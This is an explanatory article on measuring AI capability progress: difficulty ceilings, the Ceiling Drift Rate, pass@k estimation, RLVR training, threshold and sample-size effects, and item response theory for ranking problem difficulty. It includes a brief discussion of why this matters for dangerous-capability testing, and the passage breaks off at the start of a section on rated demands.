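# Measuring whether AI systems learn to solve harder problems or only get better at problems already within reach

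## The question and the measures it starts from

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress largely by the share of a fixed set of test problems, in mathematics, programming or another field, that a system solves correctly. This score can rise because the system now solves problems that were beyond it, or because it solves the same problems more reliably, more quickly or with less computation. The average score doesn't show which of these happened. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that a model whose accuracy rises from 30 to 60 percent may have learned to solve new problems, or may have become more consistent on problems it already solved sometimes.

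### One average, two kinds of improvement

Suppose a family of tasks has five levels of difficulty, with 100 problems at each level, and a system gets one attempt at each problem. Two different training runs start from the same system and produce versions A and B. The success rates, in percent, are invented.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
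| Starting system | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Version A | 100 | 95 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Version B | 90 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 52 |

Both versions gained 14 points. Version A now makes almost no mistakes on levels 1 and 2 and succeeds on level 3 about twice as often as the starting system. Version B hardly changed on the easy levels, but it solved 20 problems on level 4, where the starting system had solved none.

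A *difficulty ceiling* is the hardest level that a system solves at or above a stated success rate, under a stated budget. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (Truong and Truong, 2026) proposes a Progressive Difficulty Ceiling with a default rate of 70 percent. At that rate, the starting system's ceiling is level 2. Version A stays at level 2, because 65 percent is below 70, while version B reaches level 3. *Frontier movement* means that the ceiling rises, or that the system solves problems formerly out of reach, with the budget unchanged. *Gain within reach* means better reliability, speed or cost on problems the system could already solve. By the 70 percent standard, version B shows frontier movement and version A shows only gain within reach.

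That verdict depends on the threshold. At 90 percent, version A's ceiling rises from level 1 to level 2 and version B's stays at level 1. At 60 percent, both rise to level 3. The scores also vary by chance. On 100 problems, a true success rate of 65 percent has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so two equally able systems could easily score 65 and 70 on level 3. The 20 solved problems on level 4 are stronger evidence, but the starting system's zero there does not prove that it can't solve such problems. A system with a true success rate of 3 percent would still fail all 100 about one time in twenty.

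### Harder problems and new strategies

People often combine this question with that of whether the system has found a new way to solve problems. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) defines a strategy as a plan, or way of breaking a problem down, regardless of wording. By this definition, a system can learn a new strategy without solving harder problems, and it can also solve harder problems using a strategy it already had.

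Imagine a system that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. Difficulty is n, and the budget is a fixed amount of written working, enough for a few hundred additions. At the start the system adds one number after another and gets the sum to 50 right 70 percent of the time. Training could change it in any of these ways:

| | Old strategy | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Same difficulty** | It adds the numbers to 50 one after another, and is now right 92 percent of the time. | It pairs the numbers to 50 (1 + 50, 2 + 49 and so on) and multiplies 25 by 51. |
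| **Harder problem** | It adds the numbers to 200 one after another, and is right 70 percent of the time. | It pairs the numbers to 1,000,000 and multiplies 500,000 by 1,000,001. |

People tend to overlook the case where a system solves a harder sum with its old strategy. Summing the numbers from 1 to 50 takes 49 additions, so a 70 percent success rate corresponds to roughly seven slips per thousand additions. If training cuts that to fewer than two per thousand, the same method gets the sum to 200 right 70 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. The same change raises the success rate on sums to 50 to 92 percent. Better reliability on small steps can therefore be frontier movement on long problems, and which of the two an evaluator sees depends on the problems in the test.

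Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the distinction in *OMEGA*, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. In their "exploratory" tests, a model trains on problems such as counting the rectangles inside an octagon, and is then tested on larger problems that need the same reasoning, such as counting the rectangles inside a dodecagon. In their "transformative" tests, it trains on problems that can be solved by listing cases, and is then tested on problems that need a different idea, such as deliberately counting too many arrangements and subtracting the surplus.

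Novelty also depends on the point of reference. The pairing trick would be new to the adding system but very old to mathematicians. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts a valid strategy as novel when it is absent from a reference set of human solutions. Truong and Truong measure *structural novelty*, which is how far a correct solution differs in its parts and steps from solutions seen before. They call an expansion of the frontier genuine only when the ceiling rises and the solutions stay varied. That is a reasonable requirement for a creative system, but it merges the two questions. For someone worried about what a system can do, solving a harder task matters even if the method is old.

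### Training against a verifier

Much of the argument concerns language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and one way of training them called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). RLVR trains a model on its own attempts at problems and rewards it when a *verifier* accepts its answer. A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing a final number with the known result or by running code against tests.

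The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on a family of openly released language models, and its recipe is simple. The model receives a problem and writes an answer. The verifier awards 10 points if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model so that rewarded answers become more probable, and the cycle repeats over thousands of problems. In symbols, training looks for the model π that makes the average of this quantity as large as possible:

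v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the problem, y is the model's answer and v is the reward from the verifier. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets how strong the penalty is for moving away. The problems in *Tulu 3* included school mathematics, where the verifier compared final answers, and instructions with checkable constraints.

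The *base model* is the model before the training being studied. Many papers reserve the term for a model fresh from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, but an RLVR run often starts later than that. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from purely pretrained models for mathematics but follow common practice for coding and start from models already trained to follow instructions. To credit a gain to RLVR, an evaluator has to compare the trained model with the one that went into the RLVR stage. If the comparison uses an earlier model, the training in between may have produced the gain.

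The *budget* is whatever a system may use on a problem: attempts, tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), tool calls, time or money. More of one does not always make up for less of another. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, an agent (a model that acts through tools) has to find the nationality of a film's director. It must search for the film to get the director's name, then search for the director. If each attempt allows only one search and the model does not know the answer from memory, a thousand attempts are no better than one.

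### One attempt and many

*Pass@1* is the average chance that a single attempt is correct, or ordinary accuracy. *Pass@k* is the average chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the figure for a whole test is the mean over its problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Pass@1 over the three is 0.36. With 100 attempts at each, the model is practically certain to solve the middle problem and has a 39 percent chance on the hardest, which brings pass@100 to 0.80.

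Two models with the same pass@1 can have different pass@k scores at higher k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical model that solves every problem half of the time and another that solves half of the problems every time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but with ten attempts the first model scores 0.999 and the second still scores 0.5.

The same ambiguity affects the starting system in the five-level example. If its 30 percent score on level 3 means that it has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, then four attempts per problem raise the score to 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 percent, and the difficulty ceiling rises to level 3 without any training. If the system instead always solves 30 of the problems and never solves the other 70, extra attempts change nothing. A ceiling measured with four attempts is therefore not comparable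 to one measured with a single attempt.

In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators generate n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three. C(8, 3) = 56 of them consist of failures only, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. When fewer than k attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

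Chen and colleagues show that putting the measured success rate straight into the formula with p, which here gives 1 − 0.8^3, or 0.49, produces a biased estimate. A small example shows that the estimate is too low on average. Suppose the true p is 0.5 and there are two attempts, with k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The two attempts produce no success a quarter of the time, one success half of the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The formula with p gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, a weighted average of 0.625. The estimator with C gives 0, 1 and 1, a weighted average of exactly 0.75. This estimator needs many attempts to give stable results, since with n equal to k each problem can only score 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100.

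Pass@k measures what a model can produce, which may be more than a user receives, because picking the correct attempt out of the k is often hard without a verifier. Guessing also raises pass@k when k is large. In Dragoi and colleagues' set of probability problems, the test answers take only 30 different values, so a program that picked among those values at random would reach a pass@100 of 0.97. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256, because pass@1 and pass@k at large k can move in opposite directions.

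### What depends on the answer

If version A keeps improving only on levels 1 to 3, as it has so far, its mean score can rise by at most eight more points, to 60. It would reach 60 with perfect scores on those levels and zeros on levels 4 and 5. Version B has no comparable limit. A forecaster who had only the two averages would predict the same progress for both.

The choice of what to train next also depends on this question. Zhai and colleagues argue that if reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models could not, researchers should work on better algorithms and better exploration. If it only makes models reliable, the base model limits what they can solve, and the effort should go into pretraining and data. Which of these RLVR does is still "a fundamental and unresolved debate", according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*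 (2026).

This distinction also matters for safety testing. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, but a reassuring result may not hold for later versions of the model. Suppose the dangerous tasks are at level 4, where the starting system scored zero. Developers can still learn something about version A from that old result, but they can no longer rely on it for version B, even though both versions' average scores rose by the same amount.

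Evaluators try to get advance warning by testing for precursors, easier abilities that ought to appear before the dangerous one. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), this works only if the precursors really are prerequisites and the gap between them and the dangerous ability is wide enough for someone to notice them in time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that if the gap is narrower than expected, the dangerous ability can emerge before the next scheduled test. Improvement on problems already within reach can also be dangerous. For an attacker who gets only one try, a rise in the success rate from 30 to 65 percent on level 3 may matter more than a few first successes on level 4.

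Company rules on re-testing cover both kinds of improvement without separating them. The evaluation group METR collected such rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's policy, as quoted there, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's policy called for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model showed "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", a description that versions A and B could both meet. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has since replaced that text. According to the newsletter review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new framework introduces "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a new version meets such a description.

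## Difficulty ceilings tracked over development

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Measuring the difficulty ceiling at each checkpoint shows whether it keeps rising or stops early while average scores continue to improve. Truong and Truong, of a private research studio in Hanoi, set out a method for this in January 2026. They worry that many AI systems stop expanding the range of problems they can solve and only become more efficient at solving problems within it.

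A system's *dynamic intelligence ceiling* is defined as the highest level of effective intelligence it can attain at a given time with its current resources, objectives and structure. The formula takes a maximum over every path of development open to the system. Nobody can observe all of those paths, so two simpler measures are used to estimate the ceiling.

### The two measures

Let S(δ, t) be the share of test instances at difficulty δ that the system solves in phase t, where a phase is a stage of training. With τ as the required success rate, the Progressive Difficulty Ceiling (PDC) from the previous section becomes:

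PDC(t) = max { δ : S(δ, t) ≥ τ }, with τ = 0.7 by default

The Ceiling Drift Rate (CDR) is the last ceiling minus the first, divided by the time between them:

CDR = (PDC(t_n) − PDC(t_1)) / (t_n − t_1)

If the ceiling is level 2 in the first phase and level 4 four phases later, the drift rate is half a level per phase. A positive rate indicates that the system has learned to solve harder problems, as long as the budget stayed the same. If the rate is zero while success on the easier levels improves, the system has only gotten better at problems already within reach.

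### Workshop World

Truong and Truong designed a computer-generated crafting game, Workshop World, to supply the graded tasks. Each instance offers raw materials, intermediate items and working modules, with recipes for crafting, refining and combining them. Every recipe has a cost, and a budget B caps the number of actions. The system must build a target object that meets constraints on attributes such as power, stability and weight. Some modules interact when joined, so a system that always picks the part that looks best on its own can end up with a poor object.

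Four numbers set the difficulty. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Parameter | What it sets | Example: a water pump |
|---|---|---|
| H, planning horizon | Length of the shortest valid plan | 9 actions |
| K, constraints | Conditions the object must meet at once | 2: power of at least 8, weight of at most 5 |
| C, modules | Different modules the object must contain | 3: motor, valve and housing |
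| A, ambiguity | How much the generator hides | One recipe in five has an unknown effect |

The generator builds the recipes so that the shortest plan that meets all the constraints takes exactly H actions. It then adds recipes that look useful but lead to dead ends, without making a shorter plan possible. When A is above zero, the system has to use actions on tests to discover the hidden effects. The system submits a plan of crafting, testing and repair steps, and a simulator runs it and checks the result.

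Every instance is built to have a solution, which is an advantage for a threshold measure. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), by a different Truong at Stanford, reports that about 8.8 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, contain errors. If no system could score on that share of a level's problems, a system would need about 77 percent on the rest to reach 70 percent overall.

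In each phase, the evaluator draws instances at every difficulty level from separate random seeds and keeps the inference settings the same. The system gets one attempt per instance, which prevents it from learning an instance by retrying it. The distribution of instances also stays fixed across phases, so a higher score can't come from an easier test.

The budget B, however, counts only actions in the game, not the tokens a language model spends thinking before it acts, which can make a large difference. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps of a simple running sum when it had to answer directly, while R1, the related model that reasons in writing first, managed more than 100. If training lengthens a model's reasoning, its ceiling in Workshop World could rise with B unchanged, so the evaluator should cap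 tokens as well.

### Efficiency and novelty

Two other scores describe the successful plans. One is efficiency, the average of 1 − steps/B over the solved instances at one level. With a budget of B = 30 actions, a 15-step plan scores 0.5, and the shortest possible plan for the pump, which has nine steps, scores 0.7. No plan can score above 1 − H/B, so efficiency is comparable only between phases at the same level. Even within a level, efficiency can fall while the system improves, because solving extra instances with roundabout plans lowers the average.

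For structural novelty, the evaluator reduces each successful plan to a signature, which records the modules in the finished object and the skeleton of the action sequence. The signature is then compared with a baseline set of earlier solutions:

novelty = average of (1 − similarity to the closest earlier solution)

A plan whose closest match has a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.2.

Truong and Truong interpret novelty and the drift rate together because either can mislead alone. A system can produce increasingly varied plans without solving harder problems. It can also become more efficient while its plans become more uniform, which looks like progress even though the range of problems it can solve has stopped growing.

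### What the paper found

The results are two figures and a description of their general shape. In the early phases, success drops sharply above a certain difficulty, and further optimisation mostly improves efficiency on problems below that ceiling. In later phases, the ceiling rises while the solutions stay varied. Systems whose ceilings stay fixed converge on stereotyped plans.

Truong and Truong do not name the system behind the curves, describe its training or give the number of instances per level. They write that their objective is "not to compare specific AI systems", and they leave reinforcement-learning agents and language models for future work. The figures therefore illustrate what a moving or stalled ceiling would look like, but are not evidence that any known AI system's ceiling has moved or stalled.

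A ceiling measured in numbered levels can only move in jumps, so jumps would appear in almost any data. Truong and Truong take the jumps they report as a sign that the system restructured itself instead of improving gradually, but gradual improvement can produce the same pattern. If success on level 3 climbs steadily through 55, 61, 67 and 73 percent, the measured ceiling stays at level 2 for three phases and then moves to level 3.

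### Putting the levels in order

The PDC formula takes the highest δ, but in Workshop World δ is a list of four numbers. Suppose a system reaches 70 percent with a horizon of 12 and two constraints, and also with a horizon of 6 and five constraints, but fails with a horizon of 12 and five constraints. Neither of the settings it passed is higher than the other, so it has no single ceiling. Calculating the drift rate would also require subtracting one list from another. The curves in the paper use a single difficulty axis, which requires some ordering of the settings, but Truong and Truong don't state one.

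An evaluator can choose a sequence of increasingly hard settings in advance and check that success falls along it. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in game-like environments, raises grid size, number of objects, randomness and task length together over four levels. Average success over its 37 tasks fell from 54.8 percent on the easy level to 33.4, 21.5 and 17.3 percent on the three harder levels, and each of the four agents tested did worse at every step up. This confirms the order of difficulty only for those agents and settings. An evaluator could instead raise one parameter at a time and report a ceiling for each of the four, which would also show whether a system had learned to plan further ahead or to handle more constraints.

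Even when the order of difficulty is agreed, success may not fall steadily from one level to the next. A system that scores 95, 80, 65, 75 and 20 percent on five levels has a PDC of level 4, although it fails level 3. Sinha and colleagues apply a stricter rule to task length, looking for the first length at which accuracy drops below the threshold. That rule would put this system's ceiling at level 2. It also guards against lucky passes on levels just above the true ceiling.

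### Thresholds and small samples

The choice of 70 percent is arbitrary. The verdict on the five-level example already changed between 90, 70 and 60 percent, and a threshold of 20 percent adds a further difference:

| Threshold | Ceiling of the starting system | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 70 percent | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 percent | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 percent | 3 | 3 | 4 |

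The four rows together are more informative than any one of them. They show that A improved where success was already fairly common, and that B also solved some problems at a level where the starting system solved none. The evaluator can report several thresholds without collecting more data.

A single cut-off also treats a near miss as a complete failure. If we join the measured success rates with straight lines, the starting system crosses 70 percent at difficulty 2.0, version A at 2.8 and version B at 3.0. The strict ceiling gave A no credit at all. A more usual approach is to fit a smooth curve to all levels at once, for example

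S(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − δ)))

where c is the difficulty at which the system succeeds half of the time and a is the steepness of the drop. The ceiling for any threshold τ is then c − ln(τ/(1 − τ))/a, or about c − 0.85/a at 70 percent. This assumes that difficulties between the levels make sense, and that one steepness suits the whole range.

That second assumption can fail badly. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives an example from METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. If the data are changed so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed, its estimated limit falls by about 25 percent. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. Anyone who fits a curve should therefore publish the raw success rates next to it.

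If every step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and one error ruins the task, then measuring one ceiling is enough to calculate the rest. Sinha and colleagues derive that, under these assumptions, a system completes tasks of length ln(s)/ln(p) with probability s. The 70 percent ceiling, counted in steps, would always be 51 percent of the 50 percent ceiling. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applies the same idea to agents, by analogy with radioactive decay.

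In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord later corrected his own hypothesis that agents' risk of failing stays constant during a task. The risk declines, so the task length at which agents succeed 70 percent of the time is less than 51 percent of the length at which they succeed half the time. In the running-sum experiments of Sinha and colleagues, the risk rose instead. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, even when the researchers gave the model an error-free history. No general rule for converting one threshold into another is safe, so evaluators have to measure each threshold they care about.

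Chance is most likely to affect whether a system passes a level when its true success rate is near the threshold. With 50 instances per level and a true rate of 70 percent, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. A system with a true rate of 65 percent would still reach the 70 percent threshold 28 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 70 percent would miss it 43 percent of the time. Cutting the standard error to 2 points would take about 525 instances per level.

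*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposed that evaluators publish the number of questions and the standard error with every score. The usual calculation, which relies on a normal approximation, is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. When a system fails every question, the method gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator were certain that the system can never succeed.

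An evaluator can put a Bayesian interval or a Wilson interval around the success rate at each difficulty level, then mark the level as passed, failed or undecided. The Wilson interval is an older formula for proportions that works well in small samples. For 35 successes in 50, it runs from 56 to 81 percent, and for none in 50, it runs from 0 to 7 percent.

Some training studies instead ignore changes below a minimum size. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracks individual problems across checkpoints with 32 attempts each, and ignores reversals smaller than 0.125 in a problem's success rate. That threshold is fairly loose. For a problem with a true success rate of 0.5, 0.125 is exactly one standard error of the difference between two checkpoints, so chance alone often produces a change that large.

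### Rates of change

The drift rate uses only the first and last ceilings. Three invented runs with five phases show what it leaves out:

| Ceilings in phases 1 to 5 | Drift rate | Slope of a regression line |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first run has stalled, the second has only just moved and the third has declined since its peak. Fitting a line through all phases gives the runs different slopes, but the stalled run gets the highest, so a regression slope should come with a plot of the ceilings. Evaluators can also compare different curve shapes. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research group Epoch AI, does this for several broad measures of AI progress, testing how well each shape predicts data left out of the fit. According to the Stanford roadmap by Truong and colleagues, growth-curve modelling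 is a standard tool for education researchers, who test the same pupils repeatedly.

Errors in the first and last measured ceilings directly affect the drift rate. For example, a system that never changes might have a true success rate of nearly 100 percent on level 2, 65 percent on level 3 and zero above that. With 50 instances per phase, its measured ceiling is level 3 in 28 percent of phases and level 2 in the rest. The first and last ceilings then differ about 40 percent of the time, with half of those differences appearing as progress and half as decline. The evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the instances in each phase, recalculating the rate each time and reporting the range.

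A rate in levels per unit of time also assumes that the steps between levels are equally large. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that tests may show which of two systems is better, but that a rate of progress needs units of equal size, such as degrees Celsius. Suppose the shortest plans on five levels take 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 actions. A system that gains one level per phase advances at a constant rate in levels, while the length of the plans it can manage doubles each time. Both descriptions are correct, so an evaluator can state the rate in actions as well as levels, and avoid claims about acceleration that hold in only one of them. The unit of time needs the same care, because a phase could be a month, a thousand training steps or a fixed amount of computation.

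### A higher ceiling with the same strategy

A rising ceiling along the planning horizon H could come from more reliable execution rather than better planning. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without written reasoning.

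The novelty score is meant to detect such cases, but it depends on the baseline set. If the evaluator fixes the set before training, a system can discover one new method, repeat it in every later phase and keep a high score. If the set grows with each phase, scores tend to fall just because there are more earlier solutions to match. Harder levels also require more modules, so a system that applies its old method to them has to combine modules in new ways, and its signatures may look novel for that reason alone.

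An evaluator can reduce these problems by publishing the baseline set, scoring novelty against both a fixed and a growing version of it, and comparing phases at the same level. To decide whether the plan itself is new, the evaluator still has to compare directly how the solutions break the problem down.

### A case with published numbers

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, report data much closer to what these measures need. They trained small language models on computer-generated puzzles, continually choosing new ones near the limit of what the model could solve. For evaluation, they set aside fixed difficulty levels with 200 problems each and gave the model one attempt per problem. They repeated training four times and plotted success by difficulty throughout training.

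One task was to calculate exact probabilities for rolls of several dice. After 500 training steps, the model solved 72.6 percent of the hard problems and 20.7 percent of the extra-hard ones. Models trained by the standard alternatives stayed below 5.5 percent on both. With a 70 percent threshold, the hard band is only just within the model's ceiling, and this result is uncertain because overall accuracy had an error margin of 6.2 points. With a 50 percent threshold, the hard band is well within the ceiling. The models trained by the alternatives improved for the first 100 to 200 steps and then levelled off, which a slope from step 0 to step 500 would not show.

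In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the same training method by contrast produced its largest gains on easier levels that the model had not yet mastered, and the advanced levels remained mostly out of reach. Faro and colleagues could tell these outcomes apart because they reported success separately for each band of difficulty.

### Later work on the idea

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have used the Progressive Difficulty Ceiling or the Ceiling Drift Rate, or published criticism of them. Truong and Truong returned to the subject in February 2026 in *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization*, but used neither measure. They redefined the ceiling as the best result a system can reach without leaving a "Pareto trap", a set of courses of action from which it can move to better ones only by temporarily doing worse on some objective. Their evidence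 is a toy simulation in which agents that refuse any short-term loss stay at low levels of complexity, while agents that accept early losses reach higher levels.

If real systems behave like this, some part of their performance should dip before the ceiling rises. Success rates from every phase could reveal this dip, which a drift rate calculated from the first and last ceilings would miss.

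## How problem difficulty is put on a scale

A ceiling is reliable only if the problems are ranked well by difficulty and the ranking stays fixed while the system changes. If the problems in level 3 become easier between two phases, the ceiling can rise even though the system has learned nothing. Evaluators rank problems in five main ways: by the settings of the program that generates them, by the results of many models, by ratings of what each problem demands, by the time people need to solve them, or by how often one unchanging model fails.

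### Settings of a problem generator

A generator such as Workshop World builds each problem to a specification, so the evaluator knows the exact number of steps or constraints and can produce fresh problems at the same level for years. The evaluator still has to test whether higher settings are harder for models. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) reports such a test for a generator of puzzles about the timing of events. Over six difficulty settings, the correlation between the setting and a model's accuracy averaged −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 67.5 percent at difficulty 10 to 29.5 percent at difficulty 185.

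Other settings matter less than their designers expected. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave language models lists of conditions such as "either a is on the Blue team or b is on the Red team" and asked whether all of them could hold at once. The number of conditions had a large effect. When the conditions formed a contradictory loop, GPT-OSS-120B was right 93 percent of the time with 20 conditions, 57 percent with 50 and 40 percent with 100. But in another type of puzzle, moving the one condition that linked its two halves to a later place in the list made no significant difference. At 75 conditions, balanced loops were harder than lopsided ones, although the researchers had expected lopsided loops to be the hardest. Accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote the conditions as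 short stories, even though the logic and all the settings stayed the same.

More constraints can make a problem easier. In a standard family of logic problems called random 3-SAT, each constraint involves three true-or-false variables. With few constraints, almost any assignment works, and with very many, a solver quickly finds a contradiction. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows that a conventional solver needs the most decisions at about 4.26 constraints per variable. At roughly that ratio, a random problem is equally likely to have a solution or not, according to *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025). An evaluator who ranked difficulty by the number of constraints would therefore rate some of the easiest problems as the hardest.

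Comparing difficulty between task families is harder still. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles whose shortest solutions have a known length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Accuracy fell as solutions got longer within each puzzle, but length was a poor predictor of accuracy across puzzles.

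*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that solution length reflects mechanical work as well as difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. In a preliminary test, several models did very well on 15 disks when they could write a program that prints the solution instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect instead that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles in training. They point out that finding an 11-move crossing takes far less search than finding a 255-move Hanoi solution. On either explanation, a limit measured in moves applies only to the puzzle and answer format tested.

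A generator can also produce levels that no system could pass. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original experiments had no solution. Workshop World avoids this problem because its levels are guaranteed to have solutions.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing and infers difficulty from results. In its simplest version, each model has an ability θ, each problem has a difficulty b, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

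P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that an evaluator can fit to success rates by level, except that every problem gets its own difficulty. A model with θ = 1 has an 88 percent chance of solving a problem with b = −1, a 50 percent chance at b = 1 and a 12 percent chance at b = 3. If training raises θ to 2, these chances rise to 95, 73 and 27 percent.

Nobody knows the abilities θ or the difficulties b at the start, so a program searches for the values that best fit a table of which models solved which problems. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* for six test collections, using results from thousands of models, including 5,870 models on the 1,319 school mathematics questions of GSM8K. They sorted the problems in each collection into ten bins by difficulty. Models from the Qwen3 family, whose results were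 not used to rank the problems, did worse on each harder bin.

A common extension multiplies θ − b by a discrimination value a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For a model whose ability is one unit above a problem's difficulty, the chance is 88 percent if a = 2 and 62 percent if a = 0.5.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances the same. Two tests analysed separately may therefore have different zero points, and an evaluator has to link them through shared problems. Suppose 30 problems appear in both an old and a new test, and their average difficulty is 1.0 in the old analysis and −0.5 in the new one. Adding 1.5 to every ability and difficulty in the new analysis puts them on the old scale, so a model with an ability of 0.8 on the new test has an ability of 2.3 on the old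 scale. In the version with discrimination, the two scales may also have units of different sizes, so the evaluator also has to compare how widely the shared problems' difficulties are spread in each analysis.

Alternatively, the evaluator keeps the old difficulties fixed. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains how to estimate the ability of a model that was not in the original analysis by finding the θ that makes its results most probable, given the stored values for each problem. The evaluator can then place new problems on the scale using the results of models whose abilities are already known. The Epoch Capabilities Index links different tests in a similar way.

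Without linking, raw scores on different tests can hide progress. A model with ability θ = 1 scores 73 percent on a test where every problem has difficulty 0, and a later model with θ = 3 scores the same on a test where every problem has difficulty 2. On the linked scale, the later model is two units more able.

Problems that every model passes, or every model fails, add almost nothing to an estimate of ability. A model with θ = 5 solves a problem of difficulty 0 in 99.3 percent of attempts, and one with θ = 7 does so in 99.9 percent, so a correct answer hardly helps to tell them apart. In the simple version of IRT, a problem gives P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where P is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a well-matched problem, which the model solves half of the time, and about 0.01 for one it solves 99 percent of the time, so about 25 of the easy problems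 give as much information as one well-matched problem. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. It is 0.2 with 100 well-matched problems and about 1.0 with 100 problems that the model solves 99 percent of the time.

If all models fail a problem, the difficulty that best fits the results is infinite. Software that uses item response theory (IRT) returns a finite number only because it assumes in advance how difficulties are distributed. IRT therefore can't rank the problems that no model has solved, which matter most for measuring whether AI systems learn to solve harder problems.

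It also assumes that all models find the same problems hard, although real models have specialities. According to *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), even the version with discrimination predicts that the more able of two models has the better chance on every problem. The paper instead places models and problems on a shared map, where the distance between a model and a problem also affects the predicted chance of success.

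Difficulty can shift with language too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared difficulty rankings of the same questions in different languages and found that the rankings had an average correlation of about 0.47 on both a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. Part of this disagreement may be noise. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the precision of difficulty estimates depends mainly on how many models took the test, and that this number is often small compared with the number of questions.

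Linked scales also become inaccurate if shared problems leak into training data. Newer models then do better on those problems than their ability warrants, so the analysis overestimates their ability and, as a result, the difficulty of the new problems.

### Rated demands

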